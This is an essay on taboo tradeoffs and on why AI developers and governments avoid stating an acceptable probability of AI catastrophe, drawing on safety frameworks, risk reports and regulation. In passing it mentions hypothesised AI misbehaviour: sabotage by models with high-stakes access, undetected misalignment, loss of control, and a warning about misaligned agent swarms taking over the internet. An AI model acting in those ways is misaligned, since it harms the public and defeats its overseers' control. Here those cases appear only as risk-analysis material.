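# Taboo tradeoffs and the reluctance to state an acceptable level of AI risk

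## What a taboo tradeoff is and what stating an acceptable risk would involve

In a taboo tradeoff, people weigh something their community holds sacred, such as a human life, against an ordinary good, such as money. The concept comes from social psychology and is relevant to the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). The companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the governments that let them, accept some chance of a catastrophe in exchange for economic growth, medical progress or a lead over rivals, but they rarely say how large a chance they accept.

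*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company accepts some risk whenever it trains or releases a powerful model, whether or not it names a figure. In the paper's example, the company might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon using the model's instructions. Yet companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The most severe risk is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

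The taboo may be one reason companies are reluctant to state an acceptable level of AI risk. An executive who announced that the firm would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people to grow faster would be publicly trading lives for growth. Other possible reasons are more mundane, above all that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

### Sacred values and the tradeoffs around them

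*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members refuse to compare it with ordinary, limited goods. Typical examples are life, love, honour and justice. Secular values such as racial equality and individual autonomy can also be sacred in this sense.

Buying a house is a routine tradeoff because it exchanges one ordinary good for another. Buying a vote, or a kidney for transplant, is a taboo tradeoff because it exchanges money for something sacred. A hospital director who has one donated liver and two dying boys faces a tragic tradeoff, since saving one boy means losing the other.

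A taboo tradeoff is one that people find offensive, not just difficult. Apples and oranges are also hard to compare, but nobody objects when shoppers choose between them. Fiske and Tetlock (1997) argue in *Taboo Trade-offs* that the offence lies in making the comparison at all. In other people's eyes, someone who names a price for their children, a friendship or their loyalty to their country is not a true parent, friend or citizen, and naming a higher price does not repair the damage.

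Fiske and Tetlock trace the boundary between acceptable and taboo tradeoffs to four ways of organising social life: sharing within a community, deferring to rank, keeping things even between equals, and trading at market prices. People make tradeoffs within any one of these without difficulty, but they object when someone applies the logic of one to something that belongs to another. They object most strongly when market prices enter a relationship of communal sharing. An exchange that is unremarkable in one culture can be taboo in another, and people tend to judge a new issue by analogy with a familiar practice. AI risk is a new issue, so people's reactions to tradeoffs involving it may depend largely on whether releasing a model seems to them more like licensing a drug or selling a product.

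Tetlock and colleagues call the hostile response moral outrage, which combines a harsh judgement of the offender's character, anger, and a wish to punish. Their theory of how people protect sacred values also predicts a "mere contemplation effect", in which considering a taboo tradeoff brings blame or a sense of taint even if the person ends up choosing the sacred value. If this holds for AI, an official who asks how many deaths a project could justify may be blamed or feel tainted for asking, even if they then stop the project.

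Whether a tradeoff seems taboo or tragic depends partly on how it is described. Accepting a chance of catastrophe for the sake of a company's revenue is a taboo tradeoff. It becomes a tragic one if the benefit is described as cures for fatal diseases, because lives are then at stake on both sides. Describing the same choice in different terms is called reframing. Whether the reframing is honest depends on whether the cures are really the benefit of taking the risk.

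### What people declare and what they choose

People profess to give sacred values infinite weight, but Tetlock and colleagues add in a footnote that actual choices may contradict this. No society spends everything it has on preventing deaths, and drivers keep driving although they know that traffic kills. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017), a later paper in the same line of research, goes further and holds that deference to sacred values must decline as the stakes rise, because nobody can spend without limit on every sacred cause. People's choices then inevitably imply prices that nobody announces.

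Asteroid defence is a rare case where such a hidden price can be worked out. In a 2023 survey, 60% of American adults thought it should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA should not do it. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) compared this support with the spending. By Chevalier's rough estimate, US efforts costing about $3 billion cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 12 in a million. For a population of 340 million, that means about 4,000 expected deaths averted, at roughly $0.75 million each. The comparable benchmark from American safety regulation is $7.5 million.

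The calculation is rough, and Chevalier lists reasons why the true figure could be higher. The gap also doesn't necessarily mean people are hypocritical, since they may be bad at judging very small probabilities. But a tenfold gap is hard to reconcile with a value that cannot be given a price.

An AI company's decisions imply a price in the same way. Chevalier could work backwards from the spending because astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids strike, but nobody has a comparable frequency for AI catastrophes. An outsider therefore cannot infer a company's tolerance for risk from its releases, and the company may not know the figure either.

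### The parts of an explicit statement

A usable statement of accepted risk specifies the harm, its probability, the time period, the benefit people receive in return, and who decided that the exchange was fair. Leaving one out can make the rest meaningless. For example, an invented statement might read, "We accept a chance of at most 1 in a million a year of an accident killing over 1,000 people." It includes the first three parts but leaves out the benefit and who decided.

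One in a million is hard to picture. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (1988), likened it to picking out one particular grain from a pound of sugar in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*. It also gave one in a million as a person's yearly risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home. The gas comparison helps only with scale, because it describes one person's chance of death, whereas the specimen concerns a single event that kills many. Regulators often set separate limits for the two.

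Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits in other fields on the yearly likelihood of an event that kills 1,000 people. The limits ranged from 1 in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. The specimen would therefore meet the British limit but exceed the Swiss one by a factor of 100,000.

Each part of the statement involves choices that can change the number:

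- **Harm.** A limit that covers fewer kinds of accident should be lower. US rocket-launch rules once allowed 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The permitted total hardly moved.
- **Period.** Aviation counts by the flight-hour and nuclear power by the reactor-year. Twelve months would suit an AI company's business cycle, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would fall outside the window.
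- **Place and cause.** US nuclear rules count the population within 50 miles of a plant. Harm from an AI system could occur anywhere. A rule also has to say which effects count, for example deaths in an attack that the system assisted but not the losses of workers whom it displaced.
- **Benefit.** Maritime regulators worked out how much social benefit should offset one death by taking aviation as a model and using airline revenue to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may miss much of the value of a scientific advance.

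Stating an acceptable risk also involves deciding who sets it. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the airlines or manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Koessler and colleagues likewise regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set limits for AI. The Health and Safety Executive, however, held that experts alone should not make the final judgement, because the people who bear the risk are entitled to a say and to good technical advice.

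Unlike the specimen, a phrase such as "acceptable level" specifies no harm, probability or period. A company running a one-in-a-million risk and one running a one-in-a-hundred risk could both adopt it in good faith, and no later event would show that either had broken its word.

Estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a hard numerical limit gives a company a motive to produce a low estimate. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want numerical limits to inform decisions for now but not determine them.

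### Terms that stand near a number

A risk tolerance, or risk threshold, is the most risk an actor will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

AI companies have mostly chosen another kind of limit, the capability threshold, in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they will assess and limit catastrophic risk. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards, such as a model being able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Abilities are easier to test than risks, but they are only a proxy for them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that this approach mainly captures the possibility of harm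 and often neglects outside conditions that affect its likelihood. For a biological weapon, those conditions include how many people want one and how well a society could defend itself. A company can therefore have a detailed capability threshold without ever having decided how much risk it accepts.

Engineers in older industries distinguish inherent risk, which exists before any safeguards, from residual risk, which remains after them. A risk tolerance normally applies to residual risk. Many AI developers instead refer to marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond a baseline, such as models competitors have already released.

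Marginal risk depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In an invented example, the models already on the market carry a 1% chance of catastrophe and a new one would raise it to 1.1%, a marginal risk of 0.1 percentage points. After the release, 1.1% becomes the baseline for the next company. Ten such releases would double the total to 2%, though no company added more than 0.1 points. Ziosi and colleagues compare this danger to boiling a frog. Koessler and colleagues see a further problem if companies also include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, because each company could then justify its own recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless.

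British usage also distinguishes "acceptable" from "tolerable" risk. To the Health and Safety Executive, an acceptable risk is one that people are prepared to take more or less as it is. A tolerable risk is one they live with for certain benefits, confident that someone is controlling it properly and will reduce it further where possible. Under British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. By this standard, a company that calls its catastrophic risk "acceptable" may be making a stronger claim than it intends.

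### The value of a statistical life

Governments weigh deaths against money using a standard unit, the value of a statistical life. It is the amount that people or governments will spend on small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. On average one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life in this example. The term does not refer to what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

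Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the unit to AI. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average US output per person of about $85,000 a year. The sum is more reasonable than it may seem because it buys protection for all of a person's remaining years, perhaps forty or more, and a society could spread the payment over the decade or two in which the danger might arrive.

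A method used for pollution may not work for extinction. EPA intends the method for yearly risk reductions of up to about 1 in 1,000. A 1% risk spread over ten years is at the edge of that range, and larger risks are outside it. More fundamentally, Chevalier notes that the method assumes extinction is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, but a society's actual willingness to pay to avoid extinction may not match that sum.

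EPA proposed replacing the term "value of a statistical life" with "value of mortality risk reduction", because the old term can suggest a mugger's demand for your money or your life. The new name would not change the data or the results.

### What the evidence has to settle

Company and government documents can show whether companies and governments really avoid stating an acceptable level of AI risk, provided that readers also look for limits not expressed as a percentage. The cause of any silence is harder to establish. Experiments can show that people punish those who put a price on lives, but an executive would decline to give a number whether they feared punishment or had no credible estimate. The silence does harm only if it changes something, for instance if companies take more risk, or spend safety money less effectively, than they would with a stated limit. To learn whether speaking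 openly helps, we can look at industries where somebody did state a figure and at how the public and regulators responded.

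## What AI companies and governments have put in writing

Most AI companies' safety frameworks stem from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading companies signed in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and developers in South Korea. The signatories promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This comes close to a promise to state a risk tolerance, but under the commitments companies could also define a threshold by what a model can do, and most did.

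Twelve signatories had published a framework by late 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the twelve published frameworks for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation.

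### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The researchers graded each framework on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. A company that never mentioned a practice got 0% for it, one that barely acknowledged it got 10%, and one that addressed it in part got 25%. Firm promises such as "we will" scored higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two colleagues then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

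Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any rival on every criterion. It would get 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the group of criteria that includes setting a risk tolerance, so a company that wanted to improve in that area would find few good examples to copy.

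The percentages measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than that. xAI, for instance, had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual document that reports them. Companies also earn marks for having a commitment, however badly designed, so a developer could score for a capability threshold that it set far too high.

The scoring criteria are also deliberately demanding. They come from a 2025 proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also an author of the study, so the scores partly reflect how closely each framework matches one group's ideal. SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, to write its framework. Other methods produce different rankings. A scoring project called AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave them 20% and 21%. These problems matter less when judging whether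 a framework states an acceptable probability, because anyone can check that by reading it.

### Figures for the damage but not for its chance

Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. The rest scored below 10%. Companies did best at describing in words the harm they want to avoid, where Meta earned 75%. No company earned more than 10% for stating a tolerance as a probability together with a severity, and Stelling and colleagues found that none had done it. No company documented how it would set a tolerance.

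Some companies do put a number on the harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's figures are more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. In dollars, OpenAI's threshold is more than a hundred times higher than xAI's. Because both companies stated their figures, outsiders can compare them and ask each company to defend its own.

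They can't do the same for probability, because OpenAI's definition doesn't give one. xAI's figures also lack a probability, and they cover only misuse. xAI did not set a tolerance level for loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways people can't stop.

Meta describes specific catastrophes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, and calls them outcomes "we must strive to prevent". People write this way about sacred values, but companies also usually write this way about safety. The phrase doesn't indicate how much risk Meta would accept after its efforts at prevention.

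Google DeepMind links its capability thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened" nor "severe". The company is unusually direct about having set no limit on the risk from misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It describes these thresholds as exploratory and adds that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria".

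Companies do use numbers elsewhere in these documents. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is a generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Naver promises to re-evaluate its models every three months, or whenever performance rises sixfold. Amazon names its encryption standards. Some companies even rate likelihood. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to score a risk, and Cohere grades the likelihood of various harms from low to very high, but neither company says what score or grade would be too high.

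The companies' frameworks include numbers, but not for the chance of mass death a company accepts. A taboo would explain this omission, but so would the difficulty of estimating that chance, and we can't tell from the frameworks alone which explanation is right.

A written threshold can become awkward for the company that wrote it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, which xAI published the following month, no longer contained them. The timing doesn't prove that one caused the other, but outsiders could notice the change only because the draft had been specific. Stelling and colleagues favor explicit tolerances partly because they make any weakening visible.

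### Standards that move with the competition

Several frameworks assess risk relative to what rivals do. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own addition to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's framework also has a marginal risk clause. Meta's commitment to stop development has a similar effect, because it applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which excludes a model that only matches one already on the market.

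Suppose a company has built a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and it plans strict safeguards. A rival then releases an equally capable model with weak ones. Anyone who wants that help can now get it from the rival, so the first company's model adds less danger than it would have before. Under a marginal risk clause, weaker safeguards may now be good enough, even though the model hasn't changed. An absolute limit on the total risk to society would instead leave less room for everyone else, because the rival's release would use up part of the allowance.

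Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and moved further towards the relative approach. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, explains that earlier versions committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to "acceptable levels", whatever other developers did. Anthropic now considers that commitment a mistake when developers are racing each other. If careful developers paused and careless ones did not, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, adds another justification. Crossing a threshold could trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause, so the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one.

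The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide column asks developers for a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following that column alone. It does make three promises that depend on competitors:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
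- **All competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety measures, and will delay if it has to.
- **A competitor finds a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The standard can therefore rise or fall with the competition. The promises to delay do not cover the situation in between, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. That situation looks like the most likely one. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case it is in, and adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

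The policy also puts conditions on marginal reasoning. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and proceeds partly because others would do so anyway, it must publish a comparison with competitors, an account of the benefits and a record of its efforts to warn the public. If such reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must all approve it. The policy does not set a level of risk that would rule the decision out.

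Anthropic (2026) has since updated the policy twice. Its summaries of the updates list new powers for the trust over outside reviews, a revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, and some smaller changes. They do not mention an acceptable probability. The SaferAI scores for the other eleven companies date from 2025 and may not reflect later revisions to those companies' policies.

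### What "low" means in a risk report

The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. Unlike a framework, which sets out what a company will do in future, a risk report contains a judgement about models already in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, the first in the series, rated four threats:

| Threat | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
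|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models with high-stakes access | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Chemical or biological weapons of known types | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

On its website Anthropic says these reports "quantify risk", which overstates what the published ratings do. The February report contains some percentages, but they are relative. On sabotage, for example, Anthropic says it gives priority to versions of the threat that could greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for instance by 50% or more. The report doesn't give the starting probability, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, or from 10% to 15%.

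Anthropic also weighed the risks against the benefits, a step that might provoke moral outrage if done in lives and dollars. It concluded that continuing to develop and deploy its models passes "a societal cost-benefit test". The benefits it listed were discounts of 70–75% for non-profits, partnerships in the life sciences, safety methods that other developers can copy, and advice to policymakers. Against these it set the four risk ratings and a caveat that it may be speeding up less careful developers, an effect it found hard to analyse. It did not give a total for either the benefits or the risks. Anthropic noted that its case would have to rely more on the benefits if the risks rose, but it did not say at what level of risk the benefits would no longer be enough.

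A footnote in an appendix suggests that some figures exist. When choosing which threats to study, Anthropic says, it looks at expected damages, meaning the probability of each harm times its size, added up over all the harms. It adds that "we sometimes create rough estimates of expected damages" and that at other times it reasons informally. So at least some staff have multiplied the probability of catastrophes by their damage, the kind of calculation a taboo would discourage people from showing. Anthropic doesn't say there what the estimates were, whether executives saw them when they approved a model, or why it left them out, though they may have been too rough to publish.

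Documents of this kind record a company's finished reasoning but not the discussion behind it, and outside reviewers may see little more. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the August report. The three reviewers work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions.

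By April, Anthropic described the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than before, and the August report raised it to low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report also disclosed that the filters had been off for these chats for eleven months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two models released in September, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, kept the risk of catastrophic harm at "low rather than very low". In November, Anthropic kept the rating at low for the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2.

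Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its change from "very low" to "low" meant that the risk had doubled or increased a hundredfold. The change is harder to interpret because the company attributed it to increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. A single word combines the size of the risk with the company's confidence in that assessment. A numerical estimate could show the uncertainty separately, for instance by keeping a central figure of 0.1% and widening the range around it.

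Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) states in its headings that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to detect is "very unlikely", and that the company is "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm if such misalignment exists. The chance that it exists and the company fails to mitigate the harm depends on the probabilities behind these phrases. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance is 5% times 40%, or 2%. If they mean 0.1% and 80%, it is 0.02%. A reasonable person could call either result low, though they differ by a factor of 100.

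Reviewers have disputed how Anthropic arrives at its ratings. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that misalignment risk remained low, but complained that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold.

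In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Both can be true because the threshold measures ability rather than danger.

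In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses the risk and compares the result with those criteria. Anthropic publishes its analysis and its conclusion that the risk is justified, but its policy doesn't specify, in numbers or in words, which rating would be too high. If a future report rated the risk "moderate", nothing in the policy would automatically stop the company from going ahead.

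### How small is "very small"?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet, with potential damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. He made the warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing AI development (Amodei, 2026). He gave a timeframe and an estimate of the damage, but no probability.

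In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) came closer to addressing how much risk is acceptable. Amodei conceded that some risk will always remain, but argued that developers who choose well can make it "very small". He argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. For him, the question is therefore how to build AI as well as whether to.

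This is a fair objection to some forecasts, which treat the chance of catastrophe as something no one can change, but it isn't an argument against setting a limit. Regulators set a maximum for the chance that an aircraft's flight-control system fails because engineers can change that chance. If companies can reduce the risk from AI, they have all the more reason to say how small it must be before they proceed.

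Other passages of the essay give lengths for delays, but they are no more specific than "very small" about the level of risk. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks because it wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes a proposal that governments should be able to block models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei also suggested that companies initially wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.

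The vagueness matters because people who agree on the words disagree about what they require. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also wants the risk to be very small, but he thinks getting there would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. He reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took Amodei to mean that good engineering and moderate caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and called Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". The three disagree partly about how hard it is to make AI safe and perhaps also about how much risk they would tolerate, but without figures it is hard to tell the two apart.

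### Governments leave the level to companies

Governments set numerical limits in other industries, such as aviation and nuclear power (see the previous section), but they have mostly asked AI companies to choose their own. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, aiming to have proposals by the next summit. The statement from that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contained no such thresholds.

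The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had declined to set a level even earlier. In its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023, NIST explained that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because the acceptable level of risk depends on the organisation, the use and the law. NIST advised organisations to stop development and deployment where "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage those risks sufficiently. Read literally, that advice would apply to any company that describes its catastrophic risk as "not negligible". In practice, whether a company has to stop depends on what counts as sufficient management, which NIST left to the organisation to decide.

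The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a company can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signatories must explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable and justify their criteria. For each systemic risk, they must define measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and they must not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. However, the Code requires only that the tiers be based on model capabilities and makes risk estimates optional, so a company can comply without stating a probability.

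The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026 under the Act's timetable, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so officials may see details that the public does not, including any figure a company has given in confidence.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and lets the state seek fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It thus gives numbers for severity but only adjectives for probability, much as OpenAI and xAI do. Anthropic's policy gives no number for either and uses "catastrophic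 risk" in its "plain meaning", for harms such as existential threats.

Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework. A vague promise is hard to break, so the law may give companies a reason to avoid precise ones.

President Donald Trump has publicly described a tradeoff between AI safety and a lead over China. Reuters reported in November 2026, in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, that he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they do not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* that he told foreign leaders AI's "bad elements" need careful management but "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Like a marginal risk clause, this position makes the acceptable level of caution depend on what a competitor does. In these remarks,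 Trump didn't say how much risk a lead over China would justify.

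## Explanations for the refusal to name a number

OpenAI and xAI have published how many deaths they would count as severe or catastrophic harm, but no company has published the chance of such harm that it would accept. An explanation should account for both facts. Companies and officials may avoid stating an acceptable chance because doing so would break a taboo. They may also have no credible estimate, or fear lawsuits, rivals, blame or a loss of flexibility.

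### How people defend a sacred value

The sacred value protection model, developed by Tetlock and colleagues, treats people less like economists weighing options than like theologians guarding a faith. The process begins when someone appears to treat a sacred value as exchangeable. Tetlock and Oppenheimer (2008) explain in *The boundaries of the thinkable* that this is threatening because members of a community reassure each other that their beliefs rest on values beyond challenge. Anyone who asks what makes those values special therefore looks dim-witted or ill-intentioned.

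People feel moral outrage at those who make taboo tradeoffs, and at anyone who doesn't help punish them. If an AI company caused such outrage by naming an acceptable number of deaths, its investors and partners would therefore have a reason to condemn it too.

People also respond with moral cleansing, which means acting to reaffirm the value, for example by volunteering for a related cause. They do this partly to convince themselves that they are still good people and partly to reinforce the shared rule in public. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the mere contemplation effect occurs because people briefly accept an idea before they reject it, which is enough to make them feel tainted and want to remove that feeling.

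The model predicts that the longer someone considers a taboo tradeoff, the more it taints them and the angrier other people become. An official who agonises over whether to spend money on saving a life should look worse than one who agrees at once, even though both save the life. The model predicts the opposite for a tragic tradeoff, such as a choice between two lives, because thinking for a long time shows respect for both. A company that spent a year working out an acceptable chance of mass death could therefore face more anger than one that just declared that safety comes first.

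Which tradeoffs count as taboo can change over time. During the American Civil War, a man could pay someone else to serve in his place, but by the First World War this was no longer acceptable. Tetlock and colleagues consider the word "taboo" somewhat misleading because it suggests an automatic aversion that never changes.

### Why a comparison can do damage

The model relies on the philosophical idea of constitutive incommensurability. Two values are constitutively incommensurable if comparing them undermines one of them. Joseph Raz, the philosopher most associated with the idea, used friendship as an example. *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (Chang, 2001) sets out the argument with a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars to end a friendship. Most people would refuse and resent the offer. Raz held that someone who thought the friendship and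 the money comparable would be incapable of friendship.

Yet many people move away from their friends for a better-paid job, and they don't resent the suggestion that they might. Raz argues that accepting cash to give up a friend symbolises disrespect, while a job is one part of a life in which friendship also has a place. Similarly, many people would refuse any sum to let someone die, but would spend only a limited amount to rescue a sailor from a sunken submarine.

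Releasing a risky AI model resembles the job more than the billionaire's offer, because the danger is a side effect of pursuing other goals. Publishing the number of deaths that the benefits would justify makes the exchange direct. If Raz is right, the public may tolerate the risk more readily than a published statement of it.

Chang thinks Raz's argument fails. Someone who judges a friendship to be worth more than a dollar has compared the two and is still a friend. Being willing to sell the friendship for a dollar would disqualify them, but believing that the two are comparable would not. A person might reach that belief through philosophical reflection and treat their friends no differently. By the same reasoning, a regulator can compare lives with money without undervaluing them. Such comparisons offend people when they suggest that the person making them might be willing to sell.

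Fiske and Tetlock use Fiske's theory of relationships to predict where such comparisons will offend. Each of the four kinds of relationship allows its own arithmetic:

| Relationship | Comparisons that make sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | Who belongs and who does not | A mother nursing a sick child |
| Authority ranking | Higher or lower, but not by how much | A general overruling a platoon leader |
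| Equality matching | Differences that people can even out | Neighbours taking turns to drive to work |
| Market pricing | Ratios and rates | Wages, rents and interest |

The offence should be greater the further down the table the applied relationship is from the expected one. A neighbour who wants to drive less often because she owns a Mercedes is applying market pricing to equality matching, which is gauche. Bribing an official applies market pricing to authority ranking, which is corrupt. Offering to buy a kidney applies it to communal sharing, which many people find grotesque. Fiske and Tetlock present this order as a general tendency that varies between cultures.

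A risk tolerance based on benefits is a ratio, such as expected deaths per unit of growth. If people see protection from mass death as something a community owes all its members, a ratio is the least appropriate way to express it. A company could avoid offence by using comparisons that suit other kinds of relationships, such as ranking its risks as "low" or "very low", or promising to match its rivals' safety measures. Anthropic does both. But careful analysts also use rankings when they lack data, so this wording is only weak evidence of a taboo.

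### Trust in people who do not look

*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) offers a strategic reason why such a taboo might exist. People trust a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper more than one who first asks how long it is, because the one who asks might refuse if the paper is long.

Their "envelope game" has two players, whom we can call the helper and the partner. In each round, the helper receives a sealed envelope that contains the reward for letting the partner down. The helper chooses whether to look inside and then whether to cooperate or defect. The partner sees both choices and decides whether to continue. If the partner continues, there is another round with probability *w*. The reward for defecting is low with probability *p* and high otherwise. The payoffs, with invented numbers, are:

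| Helper's action | Helper receives | Partner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | *a* = 1 | *b* = 1 |
| Defects when the reward is low | *L* = 2 | *d* = −20 |
| Defects when the reward is high | *H* = 20 | *d* = −20 |

Suppose the partner will leave if the helper looks. Cooperating without looking is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, if

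*a* / (1 − *w*) ≥ *pL* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

The left side is what the helper expects from cooperating for as long as the game lasts. The right side is the average reward for defecting once, after which the game ends.

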